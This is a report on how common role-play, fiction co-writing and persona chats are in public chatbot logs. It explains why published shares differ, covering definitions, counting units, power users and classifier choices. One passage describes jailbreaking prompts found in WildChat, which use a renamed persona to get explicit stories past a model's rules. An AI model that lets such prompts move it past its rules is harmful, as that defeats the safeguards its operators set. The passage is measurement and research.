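# How much real chatbot conversation is role-play and character play

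## What counts as role-play, and what a share is a share of

People use chatbots to play characters, write stories and keep up a persona for weeks at a time. Some use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, and some use companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika, which are built for talking with characters or with an artificial friend or partner. Published figures for how common this is differ more than a hundredfold. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts games and role-play at 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports fiction of some kind in more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) puts role-play at about 52% of the text passing through open-weight models (models whose parameters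 anyone can download) on the marketplace OpenRouter.

All of these figures could be right at once. They cover different behaviour, on different products, and they count it in different units.

### Three kinds of conversation

Role-play is a conversation in which the model, the user or both speak as a character. For example, a user writes that she pushes open a tavern door and asks the innkeeper whether the north road is safe, and the model answers as the innkeeper.

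In fiction co-writing, the user and the model write a story, script or scene together, but neither has to speak as a character in it. For example, a user might ask for a chapter in which two sisters quarrel over a farm, then ask the model to move the quarrel to their father's funeral. The model writes dialogue for both sisters without playing the part of either.

A sustained assigned character is a persona that the model receives at the start and should keep for the whole conversation, or for many. For example, a user might set up Captain Ruiz, a retired harbour pilot who is gruff and never apologises, and talk to her every evening for a month, sometimes about the sea and sometimes about a leaking tap. On a companion app, the setup is often a character card, a text describing the character and the scene, which the app places before the conversation. This overlaps with role-play, since the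 model speaks as Ruiz throughout, but here the persona has to last, whereas the model can stop playing the innkeeper after three replies without a problem. If Ruiz is apologising by the second week, the model has shown persona drift, a gradual change in its character or manner, away from the one that its instructions or training gave it, as a conversation lengthens.

### Borderline cases

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to the kind of conversation that follows. prompts.chat, a public library of prompts, traces the "Act As" pattern back to the early days of ChatGPT. In its example, the user asks the model to act as a JavaScript console and reply to commands with only the console's output. "Act as a Linux terminal" is the same request for a different machine. Both prompts are worded like role-play, but they give the model no character with a voice or history to play, so these conversations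 belong with programming.

"You are an expert lawyer" is harder to classify. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used a prompt in its documentation that casts the model as general counsel of a large technology company and asks it to review a software licence. A general counsel, unlike a terminal, is a person the model could speak as, but the user still wants a contract reviewed. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends such roles, even ones a single sentence long, because they focus the model's behaviour and tone. One rough test is whether the request still makes sense without the role. The contract review does, whereas a question meant for an innkeeper character doesn't make sense without the innkeeper.

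Academic writing often defines role-play much more broadly. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) includes giving personas to several software agents so they can solve complex tasks together. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts role-played personas into demographic ones ("You are a mathematician"), established characters, and individualized ones built from a particular user's data. A count based on such definitions would include a good deal of office work. The deletion test also fails on the second paper's example of a mixed case, Socrates as a personal philosophy tutor. The lesson would still work without Socrates, but the model is plainly speaking as a character, so it counts as role-play.

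Some users ask for a story with dialogue. In one prompt that Gupta and colleagues reproduce, the user lays out a time-travel romance in detail and finishes with "Add some dialogues." The characters talk, but neither the user nor the model plays one of them, so this is fiction co-writing. Published counts treat such requests in at least two ways. Chatterji and colleagues have a separate category for writing fiction, so stories and poems fall outside their 0.4%. Gupta and colleagues count stories and role-play together, along with fan fiction, erotica and "what if" questions about existing characters. In the OpenRouter data, the role-play category combines role-playing games, adult content and what Aubakirova and colleagues call creative dialogue, while creative writing has its own category, so a story with a lot of dialogue could plausibly be counted in either.

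A count of role-play is most likely to miss companion chats that have no plot. A user tells an artificial friend about her day, and the friend answers warmly and asks about tomorrow, but no story develops. This is role-play because the model speaks throughout as a persona with a name and a manner, and it is usually a sustained assigned character as well. Taken one at a time, though, the messages look like small talk. The instructions that Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier (a language model that sorts messages into topics) list "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" as an example of games and role-play, but "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" as an example of greetings and chitchat. The classifier receives only the ten messages before the one it is labelling, so by the second evening these may not include the request that set up the relationship. The games and role-play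 category also includes word games with no character, such as answering each word with its opposite, so it is both too narrow and too broad to measure role-play.

The other two counts also depend on which part of a conversation is classified. Gupta and colleagues gave their classifier the first three exchanges, so it would miss a role-play that began in the tenth. The OpenRouter classifier receives up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. On an app that puts a character card at the start of the prompt, most of those characters would come from the card, so every request in the conversation would tend to get the same label, whatever the user had just typed.

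### The units

Even under a single definition of role-play, the percentage depends on whether it is a share of users, conversations, messages, text or time. A share of users is the fraction of people who role-play at all in some period, so somebody who tried it once counts as much as somebody who does it nightly. A share of conversations gives equal weight to a conversation of one exchange and one of five hundred. A share of messages gives more weight to people who write more often, and a share of tokens gives more weight to longer text. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, about three quarters of an English word. A share of time is hard to calculate from logs, because timestamps don't show whether a user spent ten minutes reading a reply or doing something else.

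A message is a single contribution from either the user or the model. A turn is one user message plus the model's reply, so forty turns make eighty messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls a turn a "round". Chatterji and colleagues classify only user messages, so their message count is in practice a count of turns.

The conversation is the least consistent unit of all. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes each WildChat conversation as a distinct session, with no accounts and no memory of earlier chats. On a companion app, one chat can run for months. If a chat that continued every evening for a month were split by evening, it would count as thirty conversations instead of one, but the number of turns would stay the same. Comparisons between products are therefore safer in turns than in conversations.

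### How length changes a share

Suppose a log holds N conversations. A fraction p of them is role-play, with a mean length of R turns, and the rest have a mean length of O turns. The role-play conversations contain pN × R turns between them and the others contain (1 − p)N × O. Divide the role-play turns by all the turns, and N cancels:

share of turns = pR / (pR + (1 − p)O)

Suppose p is 5%, R is 40 and O is 2.5. Out of every 100 conversations, the five role-plays have 200 turns in total and the other 95 have 237.5, so role-play is 5% of conversations but about 46% of turns. The 2.5 is realistic enough, since WildChat's first million or so conversations average about 2.6 turns, including any role-play. The 5% and the 40 are only illustrative.

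The formula is plain bookkeeping and assumes nothing about why people role-play. All that matters apart from p is the ratio R/O, as is easier to see in the equivalent form for odds: the odds that a turn is role-play equal the odds that a conversation is, multiplied by R/O. In the example, odds of 1 to 19 multiplied by 16 become 16 to 19. These are the shares of turns that follow from a few other combinations:

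| Role-play's share of conversations | Role-play 4 times as long | 16 times as long | 40 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 29% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 68% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 91% |

Counting tokens can widen the gap further. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so an app normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message, and a count of tokens processed includes the old text every time. If each turn adds the same amount of new text, the second turn involves two portions, the third involves three, and a conversation of n turns involves n(n + 1)/2 portions in all. Two turns come to 3 portions, three turns to 6, and forty turns to 820. If role-play is again an illustrative 5% of conversations, every role-play lasts forty turns, and half of the other conversations last two turns and half last three, then role-play accounts for about 91% of the tokens.

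That figure is on the high side, because many apps trim old messages once a chat gets long. But the mechanism directly affects the OpenRouter number, which counts input tokens as well as output tokens. It also applies to uses other than role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming requests routinely carry more than 20,000 input tokens, so token shares on OpenRouter mostly reflect how much role-play there is relative to programming, and short questions barely affect them.

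Sampling can remove length weighting from a figure, sometimes without changing the figure's label. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each, so a conversation of two turns had the same chance of appearing as one of two hundred. They reweighted the results to match the total number of messages sent. If that adjustment corrects for busy and quiet days but not for conversation length, their 0.4% is closer to a share of conversations than to a share of messages. At the illustrative ratio of 16, 0.4% of conversations would be about 6% of turns. This shows how much one sampling step can change a figure, but the 6% is not an estimate, since the true ratio on ChatGPT could be far from 16.

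### Power users and the long tail

A few users can account for a large share of conversations, just as a few long conversations can account for a large share of turns. Users who account for a large part of a dataset in this way are called power users. Suppose ten of 1,000 users start 300 role-play conversations each, and the other 990 start six conversations each about something else. The ten make up 1% of users but produce 3,000 of the 8,940 conversations, or about 34%. If their conversations were also sixteen times as long as everyone else's, the differences in number and length would multiply, and the ten would produce about 89% of all turns.

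Role-play's share of conversations can rise without anyone talking to a character for long. Some users re-roll, asking for a new reply to the same message or restarting the same scene, and the log can count each restart as a new conversation. WildChat's one-third figure depends heavily on such users, and it drops below a tenth when Gupta and colleagues count only one conversation per user. The one-third figure describes what is in the logs, while the lower figure is closer to what a typical visitor did.

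Averages also hide the long tail, the small fraction of conversations that run far longer than the typical one. A mean of 40 turns could come from role-plays that all last about 40 turns, or from a set in which nine out of ten stop after five turns and the tenth goes on for 355. The formula gives the same share of turns for both sets. But a researcher studying persona drift who wanted to see how a character holds up at turn 200 could use only the second set, and only one role-play in ten from it.

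## Role-play and fiction in WildChat

WildChat is the natural place to start because anyone can download the conversations and check how a researcher classified them, which is impossible with companies' private logs.

### A free chatbot with no account

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on OpenAI's GPT-4. Visitors could use them for free and without an account. In exchange, they accepted a notice about data collection, then clicked "OK" on a second message warning that the researchers might publish or share the visitors' data. The first release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and holds 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. Slightly more than half of the turns are in English, followed by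 much smaller shares in Chinese and Russian.

The server stored single turns, each with the earlier conversation attached. Zhao and colleagues joined these into conversations by matching the attached text, IP addresses and browser details. There are no user names, so researchers mostly count users by the scrambled IP addresses in the release. This method can count someone who chats at home and in a library as two users, and several people who share an office connection as one.

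The visitors were unrepresentative of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most were connected with IT in some way, given the setting, and note that links to the service circulated on Reddit. They also suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), a study of the private information in WildChat, suggests that some people used the service because OpenAI might ban them if they kept asking it for erotica directly. Gupta and colleagues add that the usual limits on how much one account could send did not apply.

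All of this would raise the share of fiction, especially erotic fiction. OpenAI's filter for harmful content flagged about 6% of users' turns in WildChat, and sexual content made up 88.5% of what it flagged. In ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post, the same filter flagged 0.16%. People are choosy about what they post, so the rate on ChatGPT was probably between the two.

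### Counting the fiction

Gupta and colleagues began with the 573,453 English conversations in the first release. They set aside those containing terms that usually indicate a request for something other than fiction, such as "python", "cover letter" and "midjourney" (an image generator). They then used OpenAI's o4-mini model to classify the rest, based on the first three exchanges of each, by whether the user wanted fiction, whether it was fan fiction, and whether it was sexually explicit. The classification cost almost $1,000 and took several days.

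Gupta and colleagues instructed the model to count as fiction anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts". They excluded encyclopaedic questions about existing fictional worlds, but told the model to lean towards saying yes in doubtful cases. In their one worked example, a user asks what would have happened if Arya, a character in *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady, and the chatbot briefly discusses how her life would have differed. Neither the user nor the chatbot tells a story or plays a part. They chose this example because they wanted to find fiction that a search for "write me a story" would miss, but a category this broad includes many conversations that have nothing to do with role-play.

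To check the model's work, the three researchers labelled the same 300 randomly chosen conversations themselves. They agreed closely with one another on fiction, scoring 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then compared the model's labels with their consensus. The model was right about 97% of the conversations it labelled as fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction in the sample. It did worse on explicit content, where it was right about 84% of the conversations it labelled as explicit and found only 69% of the cases.

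The model labelled 195,271 conversations as fiction, which is 34% of the English ones. About 49% of these were fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit. Explicit conversations, fictional or not, made up 10% of the English total. That figure is probably too low, given how many the model missed. Multiplying by 0.84 and dividing by 0.69 to correct for the model's errors gives about 12%. This correction is rough, because a random sample of 300 conversations would include only about thirty explicit ones. The same kind of correction raises the share of fiction from 34% to 35%.

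Gupta and colleagues also searched for the keywords "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene". The search returned 35% of the conversations, close to the 34% figure, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. Searching for "script" picks up requests for computer code, and many people ask for fiction without using any of the four words. The similarity of the totals is therefore mostly coincidence, and the hand-labelled sample is much better evidence for the 34%.

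### A few users wrote most of it

Two per cent of the users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimated the number of users by merging IP addresses from the same region that had sent near-identical prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to about 10,000 people. These are presumably only the people who asked for fiction, since WildChat as a whole has far more addresses. Two per cent of them is about 200 people, who had an average of more than 770 fiction conversations each.

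When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% to 7.1% of conversations. The share of users who ever asked for fiction must be higher than 7.1%, because if somebody asks for a story in one chat out of ten, a single chat drawn from their history will usually be one of the other nine.

The heaviest users also reused their opening prompts more often than others. Gupta and colleagues grouped together opening prompts that were nearly the same, then compared each user's number of groups with their number of conversations. A user whose 200 conversations fell into 30 groups would have a repeat rate of 85%. The average rate was 42% among all users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the 88 busiest, and 85% among the top ten.

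The most prolific user started one scene of *Doki Doki Literature Club!* (a 2017 video game) fan fiction thousands of times over several months. Each time, the user opened a new conversation and pasted in a page of scripted dialogue that broke off mid-sentence, and GPT-3.5 finished the sentence and the scene. After a number of attempts, the user usually added part of a reply to the prompt. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the user had finally got a version worth building on, and compare the process to re-rolling in games.

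The user continued the story by pasting text into new conversations instead of returning to an old one, so months of work on one story appear in the log as thousands of separate short requests.

Characters from that game appear in 22,381 conversations, far more than characters from any other fictional world. That is 11.5% of the fiction and about 4% of all the English conversations. When only one conversation per user is counted, the game drops well down the list, and *Game of Thrones* and Pokémon join the most common settings.

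Other heavy users vary their requests more. The user who requested the time-travel romance had over 900 conversations in eleven months, most of them within a few weeks. They included dozens of versions of the romance, invented news articles, and more than 200 conversations that mention the actor Matthew Broderick. Gupta and colleagues call this type of user a "story cycler" and the *Doki Doki* type an "infinite story demander". They think many of these people enjoy getting the same story with a different ending, though some may have been dissatisfied with what they got. They acknowledge that chat logs can't show which explanation is right, so somebody would have to ask the users.

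### Why earlier counts disagree

Three earlier studies sorted WildChat conversations by purpose. Two give a figure that people could quote as the share of creative use, and neither is close to 34%.

The *Washington Post* reporters Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman did one of these counts. *What do people really ask chatbots?*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives their results for a random sample of 458. Creative writing and role-play came first (21%), followed by homework help (18%), searches and other inquiries (17%), work (15%) and coding (7%). According to the newspaper's account of its method, reproduced in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, the reporters started with nearly 200,000 English conversations and cut them to nearly 40,000 by keeping only each user's first prompt of the day.

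| Count | What the category covers | Conversations counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | "Assisting" and creative writing combined | Sample of 1,000 | 61.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any fiction, including "what if" questions | All 573,453 in English | 34% |
| *Washington Post*, as given by Willison | Creative writing and role-play | Sample of 458 | 21% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any fiction, including "what if" questions | One per user | 7.1% |

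The 61.9% is high because its category, "assisting/creative writing", covers more than fiction. Zhao and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on the first message of each English conversation in their sample. The other categories were analysis, coding, factual questions and mathematics, so a request to polish a cover letter would have been counted with the creative writing. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much fiction there was.

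The *Post*'s 21% falls between the two figures from Gupta and colleagues, as its sampling rule would predict. If the 458 cases came from the reduced set, as they presumably did, a user who restarted a scene fifty times in one evening would count once, while a user who came back every night for three months would count about ninety times. The *Post*'s category also differs because it includes poems, according to VICE's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction*. With only 458 cases, chance alone could move the result by nearly four points either way.

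*Trust No Bot* addresses role-play more directly. Mireshghallah and colleagues listed 21 tasks, with separate entries for role-playing, story and script generation, character description, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). GPT-4 assigned these tasks to 5,000 English conversations, and a conversation could have several. The researchers checked twenty conversations for each task by hand. Average accuracy was 89%, and they dropped the three tasks that scored below 70%. They kept role-playing but dropped general chitchat, the task that would most likely have included chats with an artificial friend.

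In this sample, requests for explanations were the most common and story generation the fifth most common. Role-playing was not in the top five. In a looser sample of 1,000 conversations, story generation was the most common, and Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the difference to power users. Power users are surely part of the reason, since the main sample was limited to one conversation per IP address.

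But another filter removed conversations from the main sample if their first 20 characters matched another's. "Write a story about", with the space after it, and "I want you to act as" are both exactly 20 characters long, so the sample could keep at most one conversation starting with each. Stock openings must therefore explain some of the drop in story generation, along with power users, and the sample probably underrepresents "act as" role-play.

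Mireshghallah and colleagues found that erotic content was common in role-playing, story generation and jailbreaking. But the tasks can be hard to tell apart. One of the paper's examples of information retrieval is a prompt in which the user tells the model to act as an erotica writer and then sets out a scene.

### WildChat beside Bing Copilot

Because so much depends on who used WildChat, it is useful to compare its users with those of an ordinary commercial chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared users in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot who were active between April and September 2024. They used GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, to sort the conversations from both sources into the same thirty subject areas, and grouped the users by the number of days they were active.

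Creative writing and editing made up a larger share of conversations in WildChat than in Copilot at every level of user activity. Among users active on ten days or fewer, the shares were 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot. Among those active on 26 days or more, they were 14.9% and 6.4%.

Copilot is an unusual baseline, though, because it was attached to a search engine, Bing. At the start of the study period, 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups, and another 5% came from people who only wanted to reach a particular website. This explains some of the sixfold gap in creative writing. Even so, WildChat is hard to defend as a sample of ordinary chatbot use, and Hicke and Tomlinson warn against treating it as one. Across all subjects, WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's most active users.

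In WildChat-4.8M, creative writing is less common among more active users, which seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that a small group of heavy users wrote most of the fiction. Much of the explanation is how Hicke and Tomlinson cleaned the data. To exclude shared networks, they dropped every IP address with more than 161 conversations, along with addresses linked to too many countries or languages. This removed 677,000 conversations, and it would have removed a user with 770 conversations from one address. Hicke and Tomlinson also averaged over users, so a busy user who remained counted no more than anyone else in the same group.

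Hicke and Tomlinson's 21.6% is harder to reconcile with the 7.1% that Gupta and colleagues got from one conversation per user. Both figures are meant to limit the influence of heavy users, but the first is three times the second. Hicke and Tomlinson use a different category, which includes poems, songs and the editing of creative work, and their data cover every language. They also did not merge addresses that seemed to belong to one person, so a prolific writer whose address changed often would be counted as many occasional writers.

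Another possible cause is a single stock prompt that asks the model to write descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. This prompt opens 145,547 conversations in WildChat-4.8M. A classifier could easily label those conversations as creative writing, but the word list Gupta and colleagues used would have removed them.

### Role-play on its own

Nobody appears to have published a figure for role-play alone in WildChat. Gupta and colleagues count it as fiction, the *Post* combines it with creative writing, and Hicke and Tomlinson have no category for it. Mireshghallah and colleagues label it separately but show the result only as a bar in a chart. That result comes from the sample that kept at most one prompt beginning "I want you to act as".

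The closest figure comes from research on how people word their requests. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examined 317,373 opening messages from WildChat and kept the 211,414 that asked the model to do something. It used a language model to divide each message into the request, any background material, any role the user gave the model, and the remaining wording. A follow-up paper, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), reports that fewer than 10% of these conversations assign a role.

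This figure includes some conversations that aren't role-play, because it counts anything the user asks the model to be as a role. In one example from *Show or Tell?*, a user wants an old document translated from the perspective of a multilingual expert, which is a translation job. The figure also misses some role-play. If a user opens in character, for example by describing how they push open a tavern door, they have neither made a request nor asked a question, so the conversation would probably not be in the dataset. Role-play that starts after the first message is missing too. One advantage over the 34% is that Zhu and colleagues removed consecutive conversations that were too similar, which removed much of the re-rolling.

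Some assigned roles are hard to classify even after one reads them. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven popular jailbreaking prompts and found 9,845 uses, about 1% of the dataset. The most common, with 3,903 uses from 211 users, gives the model a new name for the rest of the conversation and asks for an interactive explicit story that addresses the user as "you". This is role-play, and nominally also a sustained assigned character. Other jailbreaking prompts use a persona mainly to get around the rules, and the user may lose interest in the character as soon as the model complies.

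Automated traffic is a bigger problem in WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 openings of 500 characters that at least 100 conversations shared word for word, and the conversations that begin with them make up 39% of the dataset. Most of the common openings arrived in bursts after September 2024 and seem to come from software repeatedly sending the same instructions, so Hicke and Tomlinson left that period out of their main analysis.

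The most common of these openings assigns a persona. It gives the model a name, places it in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, and instructs it to be playful and use emoji. It begins 200,698 conversations, or 6.27% of the dataset. Its wording describes a sustained assigned character, so what is probably one person's bot would add about six percentage points to the share of WildChat-4.8M conversations counted as using personas.

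Explicit content is also a poor measure of role-play. Hicke and Tomlinson classed 0.4% of conversations by low-activity WildChat users as "adult", compared with 0.6% for Copilot, while Gupta and colleagues labelled 10% of English conversations as explicit. Hicke and Tomlinson allowed one subject per conversation, so an erotic story could be counted as creative writing instead of adult. Gupta and colleagues labelled explicitness separately from fiction, so the same story would count as both. Neither study's figures separate users who play a scene with a character from those who ask for a finished story.

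The examples in Gupta and colleagues' paper suggest that finished stories are more common than role-play. The three requests they discuss at length are all fiction co-writing: the *Doki Doki* scene, the time-travel romance and a scene based on the video game *Persona 4*. In the *Doki Doki* scene, the user writes lines for several characters and the model continues all of them. The average WildChat reply is 385 words, closer to the length of a scene than to one character's turn in a conversation, although that average covers every kind of request.

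If the 7.1% is right, role-play with a plot can make up only part of it, so a reasonable guess is a few per cent of a typical visitor's conversations. Replacing that guess with a count would not take much work. Gupta and colleagues have released their labelled fiction conversations, and reading a random sample of 400 would give role-play's share of the fiction to within about five percentage points. Finding the companion chats that have no plot would require a second sample, from the conversations they did not label as fiction.

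## Role-play in LMSYS-Chat-1M and later public logs

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models. Most of these conversations were with open-weight models, whereas WildChat's users all used OpenAI's models.

### A site for comparing models

The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on a free website that the researchers ran. Without registering, visitors could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice side by side, or compare two anonymous models that the site picked at random. The site published rankings of the models to keep people coming back. The dataset covers about 210,000 IP addresses, and almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model from the same group.

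Zheng and colleagues write that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. A user who opens with an explicit scene may therefore only be checking whether the model refuses. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which studies the dataset's 777,453 English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early.

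### From prompts to twenty topics

To find out what people talked about, Zheng and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations and extracted the users' messages, including follow-ups. They dropped messages shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. They then used a small language model to turn each remaining message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings.

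They then sorted the embeddings into 20 groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with 20 centre points, assigns each message to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its messages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, they had GPT-4 summarise the common topic of the 100 messages closest to each centre.

Two of the resulting labels are erotic. Hi-Network's *Nearly 10% of people ask AI chatbots for explicit content* (2023) quotes them as "Requests for explicit and erotic storytelling" and "Explicit sexual fantasies and role-playing scenarios". Sumability's *Study Finds 10% of Real-World Chatbot Conversations Focus on Erotic Topics* gives 5.71% for the first and 3.91% for the second, which add up to 9.62%. Zheng and colleagues also class a third cluster, at 2.66%, as unsafe. The sum excludes it because its label is about toxic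 behaviour, with no mention of stories or characters.

Going by its label, the larger of the two clusters behind the 9.62% is mostly fiction co-writing, not role-play. The figure also leaves out role-play without sexual content. Hi-Network mentions a separate cluster about role-playing characters but gives no percentage for it. If that cluster were the average size for 20 clusters, 5%, the two role-play clusters would total about 9%, and all three nearly 15%.

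The labels are also rough. The 100,000 conversations would have contained about 190,000 user messages before the length filter, so a typical cluster probably held several thousand. GPT-4 labeled each cluster from only its 100 most representative messages. K-means puts every message in a cluster, so even messages that fit none of the 20 clusters well were assigned to one.

The length limits probably affected role-play more than most other uses. The upper limit is roughly 250 to 300 words. A user who pastes in a character's biography, some sample dialogue and an opening scene can easily exceed that, and the filter then drops the one message that makes the conversation recognisable as role-play. The filter also drops "I push open the tavern door.", which is too short at 28 characters. A longer question to the innkeeper about the north road would pass the filter, but without the rest of the conversation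 it could easily be grouped with travel questions.

Zheng and colleagues clustered single messages, leaving out the shortest and longest, and messages from one conversation can end up in several clusters. So even if every label were right, the 9.62% would be closer to a share of messages than to a share of conversations. Hi-Network's headline presents it as a share of people, and Sumability's as a share of conversations.

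### What the content filter flagged

Zheng and colleagues also ran OpenAI's content filter on every message. It flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations (5.4% of the dataset) and flagged sexual content in 33,968 of them (3.4% of the dataset). This supports the finding that sexual material was common on the site, but 3.4% is only about a third of 9.62%.

Part of the gap must come from what the filter missed. Zheng and colleagues expect it missed a lot, and they reproduce several requests for erotic stories that it let through. Length could also explain the gap, since by the odds formula, 3.4% of conversations would become about 9.6% of turns if the sexual conversations were three times as long as the rest. Probably both played a part, but the published figures aren't enough to separate them.

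The filter flagged users' messages in 7,083 of the 31,111 conversations with Vicuna-33B, or about 23%. The figure was about 3% for the smaller Vicuna-13B and between 2% and 5% for the other five models in the comparison, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2. Most of the flagged Vicuna-33B conversations were sexual. Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of all conversations in the dataset but about 18% of those flagged for sexual content.

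The most likely explanation is that some users found a model that would write what they wanted and kept choosing it. They had good reason to avoid some others, such as Llama-2-13B-chat, where the filter flagged users' messages in 831 conversations but the model's replies in only 53. However, Zheng and colleagues didn't remove duplicates from these counts, so a handful of people restarting the same scene could have produced much of the 23%.

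Flagged content and role-play only partly overlap. The filter should flag a racist joke or a request for an explicit story, even when nobody is playing a character. It might never flag a month of evening chats with a character like Captain Ruiz.

### Direct counts of role-play

An appendix to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) includes a direct count of role-play in three public logs, including WildChat. Suh and Chang mainly studied whether a classifier could tell which dataset a conversation came from. For part of that work, they had the language model GPT-5.6 Luna label conversations with the AI Observatory's categories, which include "Role-play / Social Simulation". The AI Observatory pools conversations from seven existing datasets to provide a source of information independent of the AI companies, according to MIT Media Lab's *We still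 don't know how people are really using AI*.

| Dataset | Role-play or social simulation | Adult or illicit content | English conversations removed before sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 9.3% | 10.4% | 46% |
| ShareGPT | 7.6% | 1.8% | 7% |
| WildChat-1M | 3.0% | 4.6% | 40% |

These are shares of conversations, and one conversation can have several labels. The role-play category covers somewhat more than playing a character for fun, since "social simulation" presumably includes things like practice job interviews.

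WildChat's 3.0% share of role-play is consistent with the few per cent suggested by its fiction counts. It is far below the 34% of WildChat's English conversations that involve fiction, which fits the impression that most of that fiction is co-writing. The labels for content generation also fit that impression, since they apply to about 77% of the WildChat conversations and 57% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although LMSYS-Chat-1M has three times the share of role-play.

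The LMSYS and WildChat figures are probably too low for the full logs. Before sampling, Suh and Chang removed duplicates, which would include most restarts of the same scene. They also filtered out stock openings by searching for seven-word sequences that occur more than 100 times in a dataset. "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, so this step probably removed a good deal of role-play.

WildChat may have lost even more. Suh and Chang started with a copy containing 837,989 conversations, about 200,000 fewer than WildChat's creators reported for the first release. They mention that the public version of the larger WildChat release leaves out toxic conversations. If their copy does too, much of the explicit role-play was gone before they started.

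The ShareGPT figure could be too high for a different reason. Suh and Chang note that processing split long ShareGPT conversations into segments, so one long role-play may count several times. Even so, ShareGPT gives the clearest evidence that role-play and explicit content are separate. Only 1.8% of its conversations are labeled adult or illicit, so at least three-quarters of its role-play must have neither label.

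The share of role-play in one log is also a poor guide to what role-play looks like in another. Using only the users' side of each conversation, Suh and Chang's classifier could tell WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they selected subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-ups and lengths, accuracy fell only to 75%. These categories therefore don't capture most of what distinguishes the two logs.

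### ShareChat and the newer Arena data

More recent logs include role-play, but their published results don't show how much. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. They found the links in the Internet Archive, and the conversations run from April 2023 to October 2025.

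Yan and colleagues sorted every user message into 24 categories that closely follow those in the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues. Games and role-play is one category and writing fiction is another, but they report only seven broader groups. Games and role-play presumably belong to self-expression, which makes up 1.2% of messages on Perplexity, so role-play would make up at most 1.2%.

Because the dataset is public, getting the missing figure would mostly require rerunning a classifier. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a copy downloaded in August 2026 that holds 129,584 conversations, including 94,086 from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude. The classifier would need a better test first. Yan and colleagues checked theirs on 100 messages and found it about 82% accurate, but a random sample of that size would probably contain only a few examples of role-play.

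A ShareChat figure would still miss a lot of private role-play because, as Yan and colleagues point out, users probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. The content filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, about half the rate in WildChat and slightly below the 3.1% in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

However, the share of conversations with at least one flagged message from either side is higher in ShareChat (9.4%) than in LMSYS-Chat-1M (5.4%). ShareChat's conversations are longer on average, so each has more chances to trigger the filter. OpenAI may also have changed the filter between the two studies.

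The site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M has also continued to release data. *Chatbot Arena Categories*, by Li, Chiang and colleagues, lists the site's own categories, which include creative writing, longer queries and multi-turn conversations, but not role-play. Suh and Chang used a release from April to July 2025 with 135,634 records, but their role-play labels don't cover it.

That release would be awkward to use to study role-play anyway. Each record is a vote between two models and may be only part of a longer session. After voting, a user could continue the same conversation, but the site switched to two new models, so different models may have played the same character within a session.

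## Counts by companies that see their own traffic

The websites behind WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M attracted unusual visitors, and ShareChat holds only what people chose to share. Companies that run chatbots can sample ordinary use, but they keep the conversations private, so outsiders can't check the labels. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so outsiders can at least check the method.

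### ChatGPT

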